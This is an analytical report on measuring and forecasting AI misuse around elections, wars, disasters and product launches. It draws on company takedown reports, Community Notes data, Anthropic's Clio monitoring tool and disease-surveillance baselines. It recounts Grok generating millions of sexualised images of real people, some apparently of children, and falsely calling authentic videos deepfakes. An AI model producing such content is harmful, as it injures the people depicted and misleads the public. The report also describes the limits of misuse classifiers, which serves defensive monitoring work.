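The share of adverts without a disclaimer doesn't measure how many deceive. An obvious cartoon may do no harm without a label, and a labelled fake may still work, since research described by The Express Tribune suggests that disclaimers don't stop false adverts from persuading people. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the many adverts that disclose nothing. A deployer has to decide whether its rules prohibit invented speech by real candidates, and that decision will determine whether it records the midterms as a surge in misuse or in ordinary business.

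The makers of some fakes hide their identity completely. Shortly before the vote, the fact-checking site Lead Stories examined two clips that imitated local television news. One claimed that the politician Troy Jackson had threatened to cut staff in half with an axe, and the station confirmed it had made no such report. The other had former staff accusing Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, of sexual assault. Detection software rated both voices as AI-generated. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, linked the Brown clip to a Russian influence operation, according to Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026).

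NewsGuard also counted false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms. By 19 October it had found 382 appearances of 27 claims (EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026)), and a week later 432 appearances of 32 claims (EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026)). These are running totals, so the extra 50 appearances would be alarming only if earlier weeks had added fewer. The tracker includes false claims of every sort, and some may not have involved AI.

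Assessments published soon after the vote support this caution. 央广网's *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a roundup on the website of China's state radio, covers three examples, and only the Hochul advert was made with AI. On election day a post claimed that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent Democratic ballots in Houston, and users shared it nearly 10,000 times. Its pictures showed a vehicle from the FBI's Atlanta office and ballots from San Francisco. Tests that year had shown that image generators would make fake ballots on request, but this post spread using only mislabelled photographs. The third example, a rumour about a dead man on the Texas electoral roll, came from a genuine text message sent to the wrong phone. Three cases are too few to give a rate, and neither this roundup nor Deck's total estimates how AI affected votes.

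### What Community Notes can measure

The closest thing to a single measure for comparing elections, attacks and wars is a record of disputed posts on X, where volunteers write corrections called Community Notes. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, but it publishes the data on every note. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, searched these notes for words connected with AI.

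Around the 2024 US election, 1.5% of notes mentioned AI. In early 2026, the share stayed at about 7% to 8% for two months. Such notes surged after gunmen killed fifteen people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach, Sydney, on 14 December 2025, and again after violence connected with immigration enforcement in Minnesota. They peaked during the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Users wrote more than 5,000 of them in the first weeks of the war.

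A note records one volunteer's opinion, and Brookings warns that a mention of AI doesn't mean anyone used it. The search terms were also broad. They included "ai", "chatbot" and "bot", so a note in which a volunteer called an account a bot would count even if the account had posted an authentic photograph. Another term was "Palm", the name of an older Google model, which could presumably match a note about Palm Beach.

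False accusations of fakery inflate the series further, because a note that repeats or rebuts one counts as a mention of AI. During the Iran war, X's chatbot Grok labelled videos of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, as deepfakes, which fed rumours about where he was. Some amateur investigators used AI detection tools to dismiss authentic images. Politicians and their supporters can also call a real picture fake because it embarrasses them, a tactic known as the liar's dividend.

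Loose search terms probably catch a similar share of notes each month, so they raise the whole series without making it grow much. Even if every match in 2024 had been an accident, the share would still have risen by about six percentage points since then. As AI output becomes more realistic, people have more reason to suspect AI, so false accusations could explain some of the growth, though it is hard to say how much.

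Notes also miss many false claims. NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false midterm claims it checked on X had no note, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026). A dramatic event can also produce more notes simply by attracting more of the volunteers who write them. AI's share of notes is therefore a safer measure than the number of AI notes, since the extra volunteers will also write about old footage and video-game clips. Brookings describes the number of AI notes reaching a record in the war while their share stayed in a narrow range. One explanation is that the war increased disputed posts of every kind, and AI's portion of them stayed roughly the same.

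### Separating a peak from a rising trend

The share of notes mentioning AI in early 2026 was about five times as high as at a presidential election 16 months earlier. That increase is much larger than any single event's visible effect on the share. Anyone who compares an event with an old baseline will therefore attribute to the event growth that would have happened without it.

Suppose users of a video generator request 400 fake news clips in December, 500 in January and 600 in February. A war begins on 1 March, and they request 1,000 that month. The war added about 300 requests, because the monthly total was already rising by 100 and would have reached 700 in March without it. Comparing March with December would wrongly suggest that the war more than doubled misuse.

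In April the requests fall to 800, the number the earlier trend would have produced by then, so the war's effect has ended. A manager who compares April with the last month before the war will see an increase of 200 and may keep emergency measures in place. The deployer needed temporary help with 300 extra requests in March. It also needs to add permanent capacity for another 100 requests every month, which it would have needed even without the war.

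### What people used AI for in 15 crises

*Adding Fuel to the Fire*, a report published by the Alan Turing Institute in February 2026, identified at least 15 major international crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI "information threats" played a role. These threats include deepfakes, networks of automated accounts and attempts to corrupt the data chatbots learn from. The researchers reviewed existing studies, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

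The list includes only crises where somebody had found connected AI content, so it cannot show how often crises pass without any. AI played a role in three quarters of the major crises in those 18 months if there were 20 of them, but in only a tenth if there were 150. The institute's earlier work avoided this problem by starting from all 112 elections, including the 93 with no known interference.

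The cases are more useful as a guide to the varied content users will ask for. After the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, people made songs calling on listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the attacker, and cartoons of white men chasing Muslim caricatures. Some of this material appeared within 24 hours, according to Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board*. It was meant to provoke violence, and anti-Muslim riots followed. But extremists used a written story, which misidentified the suspect, to organise the protests. The story first appeared on Channel3Now, a news website that apparently relied on AI with very little human editing.

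During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people used AI to invent military events. A deepfake showed Pakistan's prime minister appearing to concede defeat, and fabricated battlefield footage showed drones entering the country. Similar fakes appeared during the war between Israel and Iran a month later, but this time senior officials also posted them under their own names. Iran's supreme leader shared an AI-generated picture of missile strikes that received over six million views. Israel's foreign minister posted an AI-made video of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison that showed a precise strike destroying only the gates, although the real attack killed civilians.

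Terrorist attacks led to fakes about particular people. After the Bondi Beach attack, an AI-generated image showed make-up artists applying fake blood to Arsen Ostrovsky, a human rights lawyer who had survived it (Open Forum, *Capturing the narrative*, 2026). The image supported a conspiracy theory that Israeli intelligence had staged the attack, and received more than 10 million views (Stockwell, *Riot Starter*, 2026). A manipulated video made the premier of New South Wales appear to claim that one of the attackers was an Indian national.

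Some harmful uses had no malicious purpose. When the FBI released blurred photographs of a suspect after the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, internet users ran them through AI tools to sharpen them. The tools invented details and in some versions changed the shape of the suspect's face, which could have led people to accuse a stranger. A request to sharpen a photograph breaks no obvious rule, and many of these users probably thought they were helping the police.

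Stockwell also includes mistakes by chatbots, such as Grok identifying old footage from an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. These errors matter in a war, but they are product failures and the user may have asked in good faith, so a deployer should leave them out of any estimate of misuse demand.

### Scams that exploit elections

Scammers exploit elections, as do propagandists. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, lists financial scams, disinformation and attempts to reduce turnout among the ways people misused AI in the 2025 elections. A scammer might clone a candidate's voice to recommend an investment, or collect campaign donations and keep them.

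There is little evidence on how common these scams are. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found about 1,300 newly registered web domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026, ten months before the midterms. Campaigns, local officials and journalists also register such names. At the rate found for pandemic-related domains, about nine of these domains would appear on phishing blacklists, which miss many scams.

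Whether elections add to fraud probably depends on the scheme. Investment scammers impersonate trusted people all year, and a campaign mostly gives them new people to impersonate, which would be lure substitution rather than additional fraud. Fake fundraising is more likely to grow, because more people are willing to send money to a candidate in the last weeks before a vote, just as more are willing to give to a relief fund after a flood. Both predictions are inferred from how the schemes work and cannot be tested with the domain figures.

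### Opportunists and state operations

Opportunists make political fakes to get attention or money, and states make them to influence opinion over years. The two groups respond to events differently.

Opportunists can react within hours. After a driver hit people at Liverpool football club's victory parade in May 2025, speculation began online that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker. Stockwell reports that 40% of these claims came from inauthentic accounts that seemed to be seeking advertising revenue. The same motive may explain Channel3Now, a website apparently set up through a service that sells AI-written sites as a source of passive income. Brookings notes that AI-generated videos of imaginary attacks drew millions of views in the first two weeks of the Iran war. Views earn money on X, although the company has since announced penalties for posting such videos without disclosure.

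People like this have no reason to stay with a subject after the public loses interest, so they probably cause much of the sharp rise and fall in misuse around an event. But they may not add to the total, since an account that posts fake missile strikes in March may have posted fake storms in February.

State operations run over longer periods and exploit events as they occur. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, examined cases in which people acting for the Kremlin had exploited events in the UK, including the Princess of Wales's absence from public view in 2024, the claims of biased policing after Southport, and the later disorder in Ballymena, Northern Ireland. These subjects had little in common except that each was already dividing or unsettling people. After the Bondi Beach attack, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which was already operating, shared the fake image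 of Ostrovsky.

A state at war may increase its propaganda efforts as well as change their subject. Brookings describes a coordinated deepfake campaign in the 2026 war, in which identical videos and captions appeared in the same periods. One report traced the campaign to the Iranian government. Iran had experimented with generative AI before, including around American elections. But it was much weaker militarily than the United States and Israel combined, so it had a strong reason to exaggerate its successes and turn the American public against the war. The war probably increased demand for misuse in this case, for as long as the fighting lasted.

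An influence operation can start preparing for an election long before it posts any political content. NewsGuard identified 294 fake accounts on the social network Threads, many of them posing as people looking for dates. It believes a Chinese operation intends to use them to influence Taiwan's next election. If the operators use a language model to write the profiles and messages, the model's deployer will see flirtatious messages in its logs but nothing about Taiwanese politics until the operators change the subject, and by then the accounts may already have followers.

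## What AI companies' own usage data show

Fraud complaints and viral fakes show what people did after using a model, if they used one at all. AI companies have records of the requests themselves, and since 2024 some have published figures from these records. Most of the figures describe ordinary use, such as voters asking how an election works, so a rise in such use around an event doesn't show whether misuse also rose.

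### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studies its logs with a tool called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio*. A model first summarises each conversation by answering a set question, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means groups the summaries whose embeddings are closest. A model titles each group based on a sample from it, then sorts thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings. Staff can browse the result as a map and colour it by how fast each topic is growing.

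In this form of Clio, no employee reads the conversations. The tool discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts, and a final automated check removes any description that still contains private information. The researchers tested the sorting on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a deployer could afford to repeat it every day of a crisis.

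The version Anthropic uses for safety work has fewer of these protections. It keeps the small groups, and a few authorised staff can trace a result to particular accounts and read conversations that look like violations. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but together they showed that somebody was producing spam through automated accounts.

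Clio is much weaker at finding a lone offender, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't establish what a user intended or prove that a kind of misuse is absent. The 94% score measures how well it recognises topics, which is easier than recognising deceit.

### Election use and election misuse in 2024

Elections accounted for less than 0.5% of all activity on Anthropic's products in 2024, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024). In about two thirds of the election conversations in the week of the vote, users asked Claude to explain or analyse politics. In others, they asked for translations or teaching material.

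Misuse was a small part of this. Anthropic took about 100 enforcement actions over elections worldwide during the year, including warnings and some bans for repeat offenders. Most violations involved political campaigning, which the company's rules prohibit even when it is honest, such as writing a leaflet for a local candidate. Anthropic also extended its rules in May 2024 to cover influence campaigns, voter targeting and impersonation, so more kinds of use counted as violations later in the year.

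The company gave only a yearly total, so the data don't show whether violations clustered before the US election as the ordinary questions did. It also didn't say how many conversations it handled, and one ban can follow many conversations, so the 100 actions don't give a base rate.

OpenAI published a far bigger number, estimating that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests (about 8,000 a day) for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the same election. Because ChatGPT refused these requests regardless of their purpose, the total includes jokes and harmless portraits as well as any attempts at forgery. A user who tried five wordings was presumably counted five times. Without a figure for an ordinary month, it isn't clear how many of the requests the election caused.

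The two companies' figures differ by a factor of 2,500, mainly because Anthropic counted the times it acted against users and OpenAI counted refused requests. Neither figure measures the demand for misuse.

### What the 2026 primaries did to political questions

The best test of how an event changes ordinary requests comes from the US primaries of May 2026, in which parties chose candidates for the November midterms. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Free Systems, used data Anthropic had released on conversations in April and May, broken down by topic and state. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, and eight of them had enough political conversations for Anthropic to report both months. The study compared these eight with 22 states that voted later. National news would have affected both groups, so a difference between them would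 suggest that the primaries had an effect.

The share of conversations about politics rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% in the eight states and barely changed in the other 22. The researchers estimated that the primaries added about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%.

With only eight states, an unusual month in one or two of them could produce a gap this large. The researchers therefore ran the same comparison on all 210 topics in their data, most of them unrelated to primaries. Only two topics rose more strongly than politics in the states that voted in May. If the primaries had no effect, politics would rank in the top three by chance about once in 70 attempts. Related subjects such as geopolitics and news writing showed no similar rise. The true effect may be larger than 20%, because Google searches for "primary election" were already climbing in the eight states in April, the study's baseline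 month.

The study measured people looking for information. Nearly half of political conversations ended in an explanation, more than a fifth in an analysis or summary, and 3% in advice. The study did not examine misuse, but if the amount of misuse stayed the same, the extra questions would have lowered its share of all conversations.

Tax questions fell from 0.34% of Claude conversations in April to 0.14% in May, after the filing deadline of 15 April. This drop of 0.2 percentage points is about twice the effect of a primary. Monthly averages also understate the change. If tax questions had fallen to their May level immediately after the deadline, they would have averaged about 0.54% in the first half of April, almost four times the May level. A monthly average would similarly understate a burst of misuse that lasted a few days.

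Free Systems forecast that politics would reach about 0.7% of American conversations around the November midterms. It based this on Oregon, where about 37% of adults voted in the primary, close to the 40% to 45% it expected to vote in November. Oregon also had the biggest rise in political conversations of the eight states. The largest of eight results is usually partly due to chance, so the forecast may be too high. No public data that could test it appear to have been released by early December. Anthropic's figure of just over 1% before the 2024 vote is not a fair comparison, because that was a presidential election and the company defined the subject differently. The share can also fall while the number of political conversations grows, if use of Claude for other work grows faster.

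### Which influence operations followed events

The most detailed public evidence on misuse itself is in the case reports that companies publish about accounts they have banned. OpenAI issued general reports in October 2025 and February 2026, followed by *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and, in October 2026, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Together these five reports cover 11 influence operations:

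| Operation and apparent origin | Main subject | Link to an event |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Sanae Takaichi, China | Japanese politician, later prime minister | Followed her remarks on Inner Mongolia |
| "Trolling Stone", several countries | Alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Formed around his arrest |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iran | World affairs and the Middle East | Sped up after the Iran war began |
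| "Tech and Tariffs", China | US trade and technology policy | Possible, but with two candidate events |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", China | US electricity prices | None apparent, though it used current news |
| "Stop News", Russia | Africa and Ukraine | None apparent |
| "Nine—emdash Line", China | South China Sea, Hong Kong activists | None apparent |
| "No Bell", Russia | African politics | None apparent |
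| "Fish Food", Russia | Praise of Russia, attacks on Ukraine | None apparent |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | A "sovereignty index" that flatters Russia | None apparent |
| "Dark Clark", Russia | Ukraine's reputation in Latin America | None apparent |

In mid-October 2025, soon after Takaichi criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit her. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same operation, which had apparently gone ahead without the model's help. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag online from late October and new attacks in November, after Takaichi suggested that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan. Her remarks gave the operators a new target but may not have increased their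 total number of attacks. According to the user's reports, the wider programme had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Without her remarks, the operators would presumably have attacked someone else that month.

The "Trolling Stone" operation took much longer to appear. Newspapers reported the arrest of the alleged cult leader, Konstantin Rudnev, at the start of April 2025, but the operation's Facebook pages, which posed as Argentine news outlets, date from 14 and 15 October. A contractor in Pakistan who was involved in the operation asked ChatGPT for help with instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day. A deployer that had added reviewers for a month after the arrest would probably have withdrawn them long before these pages appeared.

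The Iranian operation is the best evidence in the group that an event can increase activity. It placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, and articles appeared more often once the United States and Iran were at war, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators also generated social media comments about the war. But editors presumably wanted more on Iran once the fighting started, so the operators could have been offering just as many articles before. The first known article came out a month after the earlier war between Israel and Iran, so that war may have prompted the whole operation.

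OpenAI thought the timing of the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign was notable because it took place as President Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and followed a Communist Party meeting that made AI a national priority. These events came within weeks of each other during a long trade dispute, so it is hard to say whether either one triggered the campaign.

Many of the other operations look like routine work. "Stop News" was apparently run by a Russian marketing company, which resumed after an earlier ban and also used ChatGPT to write adverts for unlicensed gambling. The website of the International Burke Institute dates from February 2025, and OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it sampled there were copied from other people. In "Dark Clark", Russian operatives ran a fake research centre whose local employees seem to have worked in good faith. Antoniuk (2026) reports in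 *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the operation's activity also appeared designed to influence domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

Elections can still prompt dedicated influence efforts. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* lists a Russian operation on Germany's 2025 election among the cases in an earlier OpenAI report. The main user behind "Fish Food" asked ChatGPT about electoral procedures in Burundi and Cameroon, and had it edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently somewhere in Africa. This user's most ambitious plan had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Deployers can receive requests like these well before a campaign begins.

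Anthropic's cases are harder to date. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case, which Basu (2026) describes in *Anthropic report*, was an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces. The reporting period starts almost three months before the war, so it doesn't establish that the war prompted the operation, though that is the obvious explanation. Anthropic also says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so it would probably leave out a surge of ordinary charity scams after a hurricane.

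### Scammers, and people checking for scams

None of the scam networks in OpenAI's reports depended on a particular event. In October 2025 OpenAI described networks from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that sold fake investments. They used ChatGPT mostly to write and translate messages, though the centre in Myanmar also used it to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. Another Cambodian group advertised a fake dating agency to young Indonesian men and, judging by its own messages, dealt with hundreds of targets at a time. Such businesses have workers to keep busy every day. They could easily use a flood or an election as a lure, but the published cases don't show this.

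OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. Any scammers OpenAI failed to detect would lower the true ratio.

The estimate matters most to a deployer that counts requests by keyword. Suppose that in a normal week 1,000 requests contain the text of a scam message, 750 from people checking whether it is a scam and 250 from scammers. After a hurricane, the checks double to 1,500 while the scammers' requests stay at 250. The deployer sees 1,750 requests, a rise of 75%, although misuse has not increased.

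### The Grok image surge

The largest documented surge came from a product change. In late December 2025 the social network X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok, a chatbot from X's parent company, xAI. People began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest grew further on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

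The New York Times found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with about 300,000 in the previous nine. The newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

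The estimates differ partly because the campaign group counted men and children as well as women. Both count images Grok produced, so they leave out requests it refused. They also include pictures that may have broken no rule, since an image alone doesn't show whether the person in it requested or agreed to the edit. Even if half of the newspaper's 1.8 million images were made with consent, the remaining 900,000 would be three times as many as all the images Grok had posted in the nine days before.

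X restricted image generation on the site to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, but people could still use Grok's separate app. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reporters continued to find ways around the restrictions. At the campaign group's estimated rate, each day before the first restriction added about 270,000 sexualised images.

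Some of these users may have moved from "nudify" apps, which already offered to undress people in photographs. This shift is unlikely to explain most of the surge, though, because the button was free and on a site people already used, and people could see from every public result what they could ask for. In October 2024, when Anthropic launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer, it ran Clio on a large sample of the new conversations to look for harms it had not predicted, and acted against some accounts.

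### What the published figures leave out

No company publishes daily counts of misuse attempts. Without such counts, including refused requests, outsiders can't tell whether an event increases misuse or only changes its subject. The Grok figures come closest to a daily record, and they exist only because Grok posted its images where outsiders could count them. People who generate scam messages or fake documents in private chats leave no such public record.

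The cases companies publish depend heavily on where their investigators look. OpenAI learned about one Cambodian scam because the scammers happened to text one of its investigators, and it began looking into "No Bell" after a tip from Meta. In the months before the 2024 election, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about US politics and then ran Clio on them. Most of the accounts it removed as a result had done ordinary campaign work.

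The automated systems also make mistakes. When Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a second model's judgement, they found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, too.

Running totals cannot replace regular counts over time. In October 2024, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations. SAN's *OpenAI* described all of them as attempts to influence elections, although the company's count included hacking groups. A year later, the total since February 2024 was over 40. These figures are too rounded to show whether OpenAI disrupted more operations in the election year than in the following year.

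A complete daily record from one company would still miss misuse that moved to other models. The user who wanted to discredit Takaichi also described colleagues running Chinese models on their own machines, and ChatGPT's logs contain very little from the weeks of that campaign's launch.

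## How to forecast a surge and detect its start

A deployer can count the misuse attempts it detects each day. To turn that count into a warning system, it also needs a list of coming events, outside signals that change before the count does, an estimate of the normal daily count, and a rule for deciding when the count is abnormally high. Health agencies face the same problem when they look for outbreaks in noisy daily figures, and much of the useful evidence comes from them.

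### The event calendar

The calendar lists scheduled and seasonal events by country and language, with the misuse the deployer expects from each. It also gives the date by which the deployer must finish preparing. Part of a calendar for 2027 might look like this:

| Event | Places and languages | Expected misuse | Finish preparing by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax deadline, 15 April | United States; English, Spanish | Messages posing as the tax authority, forged income documents | Mid-January, before filing opens |
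| French presidential election, April | France; French | Fake news clips, cloned voices, false fundraising | January |
| Atlantic hurricane season, from 1 June | United States, Mexico, Caribbean; English, Spanish, French, Haitian Creole | False relief appeals and aid claims, fabricated rescue pictures | Mid-May |
| Women's World Cup in Brazil, June and July | Brazil and all qualifying countries; Portuguese and many others | Fake tickets, travel and streaming sites | The first ticket sale |

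The dates in the last column depend on when misuse starts, which can be long before the event. SiliconANGLE's *CSC report finds FIFA-themed domain registrations surging* (2026) says that the domain registrar CSC found 65,590 web domains containing "FIFA" that outsiders had registered between January 2022 and 21 April 2026, or about 42 a day. eSecurity Planet's *FIFA World Cup 2026* reports 1,412 registrations in a single day when the line-up of teams for the 2026 men's World Cup became final. Only 163 of the names mentioned tickets, and those clustered around schedule announcements and sales windows. A calendar that listed only the opening match would leave out these dates.

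Official warnings come too late to serve as a starting signal. *FBI warns of torrent of scams and deepfakes* (Collins, 2026) reported the bureau's alert about the US midterms on 19 October, 15 days before the vote. Researchers had already tracked more than 62,000 domains with election-related names created since September 2025, according to *Don't let fake election websites fool you before 2026 midterms* (Knutsson, 2026). Some were active shops that copied campaign branding to collect donations.

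The deployer should keep each entry after the event has passed and record what followed, even if nothing did. It will need those cases later to test its forecasts.

### Leading indicators

A *leading indicator* is a measurement that tends to change before misuse does. Some give useful warning of the event but little information about how much misuse will follow.

| Indicator | Lead time | Main source of false alarms |
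|---|---|---|
| Storm forecasts | About five days for a storm's path, seven for its formation | Storms that weaken or miss populated areas |
| Search interest | Up to weeks before a scheduled event, none before a shock | Ordinary curiosity |
| New domains and certificates | Months before a scheduled event, hours after a shock | Speculators, lawyers and real charities |
| Relief-programme announcements | About two weeks for the first US pandemic payments | Programmes with strong checks |
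| Fraud hotlines and fact-checkers | Usually none | Publicity that makes more people complain |

Storm forecasts have the best record. The US National Hurricane Center issues one every six hours and later compares it with the storm's actual path. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives an average position error for Atlantic storms in 2025 of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (300 km) at five days. Individual forecasts can be much more accurate. Four days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, the predicted path was off by only about 11 nautical miles, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Verification Report 2025 Preview*.

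A forecast error of 300 km often matters little when a storm is heading for the US Gulf coast, because scammers will imitate the same federal agency in the same language wherever it lands. In the Caribbean, the same error can mean that the storm hits Cuba instead of Jamaica, which has a different government and language. The larger problem is that many storms lead to no noticeable misuse. The Atlantic had 13 tropical storms in 2025, of which five became hurricanes, so a deployer that called in extra reviewers for every named storm would often have had nothing for them to do.

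The evidence on search interest comes from disease forecasting. *COVID-19 hospitalizations forecasts using internet search data* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) combined Google searches with pandemic data to predict US hospital admissions two weeks ahead. On 2021 data not used to fit the model, its errors were substantially smaller than those of other public models. *Modeling COVID-19 incidence with Google Trends* found that adding searches to case counts improved forecasts of cases in Nigeria, but did not recommend replacing the counts with searches. People who feel ill may search for their symptoms before they go to hospital, but scammers have no similar reason to search for "hurricane relief fund" before imitating one. A rise in such searches therefore mostly measures how many people might fall for a lure.

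Deployers can also anticipate misuse around a new relief programme, because its rules are public before payments begin. Hotlines and fact-checkers mostly hear about misuse after it has reached the public, but they can still help a deployer confirm an alarm or show reviewers what current fakes look like.

### What new domain names can predict

Fraudsters often need a website, and outsiders can see new domain names as soon as they are registered. Stemler and Fetterman, in *Predicting Cyber Fraud Through Real-World Events*, analysed 213 million names registered between 2023 and 2025. Names related to natural disasters averaged 313 a day. They surged within hours of the first evacuation alerts for the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles in January 2025, and that month had the highest total in the study.

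BforeAI's *Threat Research Report* on the Los Angeles fires points out that people have time to register domain names before a hurricane, whereas they register them in reaction to a wildfire. But early registrations are often unrelated to a particular storm. CircleID's *Lessons learned from Harvey and Irma* (2017) reports that the same people register legal and insurance domains for every name on the official hurricane list, a year or more ahead. The pattern isn't universal. The SANS Internet Storm Center found 15 new domains containing both "hurricane" and "ida" in August 2021, when Hurricane Ida struck, and none in the previous three months. Two of the 15 were aimed at people looking for lawyers, and most of the sites were still empty.

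*A First Look at COVID-19 Domain Names* (Kawaoka, Chiba and colleagues, 2021) identified about 167,000 domain names containing "covid" or "corona" and found that registrations peaked around March 2020, about a month before the first worldwide peak in infections. Microsoft's count of COVID-themed attacks also peaked in the first half of March, so a deployer waiting for the domain peak would have got little or no warning of the attacks.

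The share of domain names that are malicious varies so much between studies that it is hard to use. Bitaab and colleagues found 0.22% of pandemic domains on phishing blacklists, while Kawaoka and colleagues put the malicious share at roughly 4%. The University of Georgia's *World Cup Scams Are Getting Harder to Spot* reports that about one in 41 World Cup domains (2.4%) already looked suspicious or malicious by early May 2026. Global Security Mag's *16% of U.S. Election-related Domains Created in September Were Malicious* gives a far higher figure for September 2020. Much of this range probably reflects differences in the definition of "malicious" and in the time between registration and checking.

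The most informative comparison comes from a single study, in which Stemler and Fetterman classed 24.26% of disaster-related domain names as fraudulent, against 23.10% of all new ones. They warn that both rates are probably too high, because they judged each domain by the past behaviour of its internet address, which many sites can share. But the same flaw affects both rates, so they can still be compared, and they differ by only 1.16 percentage points. A deployer can therefore learn almost nothing about whether a site is fraudulent from a disaster word in its domain name.

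Blacklists take too long to identify malicious domains. *DarkDNS* (2024) examined 42,358 domains that disappeared very soon after registration, a group that two large registrars described as mostly malicious. Blacklists flagged only 5% of them, and 94% of those flags came after the domain had disappeared. Even specialists disagree about when a peak occurred. For COVID-themed malicious sites, *Data-Driven Characterization and Detection of COVID-19 Themed Malicious Websites* (2021) cites one tracker with a peak of 18,495 on 25 March 2020 and another with a peak of 3,981 on 20 March.

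A deployer can use new domains to learn which agencies and funds fraudsters may imitate, but should not use their number to predict how many requests it will receive. Some fraudulent domains stay dormant for months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Thousands of Fake FIFA Domains Target World Cup Fans* describes more than 4,300, most of them dormant until the tournament approached. The trend can also depend on which keyword is counted. According to figures in PBS News, the number of new domains containing "vote" rose by more than a third between January and the month starting in mid-April 2026, while the number containing "election" fell by about an eighth.

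### Estimating a normal day

The *baseline* is the number of flagged requests a deployer would expect on a particular day if no event were under way. A simple average is a poor baseline. Suppose a classifier flags 40 requests each weekday and 24 each weekend day, for an average of about 35 a day. A Sunday with 35 flags would look normal, even though that is nearly 50% more than usual for a Sunday.

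A better baseline multiplies an overall level by factors for growth, weekday and season. If the service averaged 32 flags a day last year, has grown by 25%, and usually gets 10% more on Tuesdays and 10% less in June, the expected number for a Tuesday in June is 32 × 1.25 × 1.1 × 0.9, or about 40. Public holidays need their own factor.

Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, tested three established systems on simulated health data with added outbreaks of known size. RAMMIE, which English health officials used for daily data, adjusts for weekday, month and holidays, and the researchers added a long-term trend. Farrington Flexible also adjusts for trend and season, and it gives less weight to past outbreaks so that they don't make a new one look normal. EARS, an American system, compares each day's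 data with a recent average, which can cover as few as seven days.

Among the versions that raised no alarm on more than 90% of ordinary days, Farrington Flexible had the best sensitivity and specificity, meaning it raised an alarm on the most outbreak days and the fewest ordinary days. RAMMIE was the most likely to detect an outbreak at some point, and typically did so two to three days earlier.

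The UK version of Farrington Flexible uses five years of history, according to *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*. Few deployers have five years of comparable logs, because their products and classifiers change too often. EARS is a practical starting point for a new service, but with a week of data it can't distinguish a surge from the usual December rise in shopping scams. One version of EARS leaves the two most recent days out of the average, so the start of a surge doesn't raise the baseline used to detect it.

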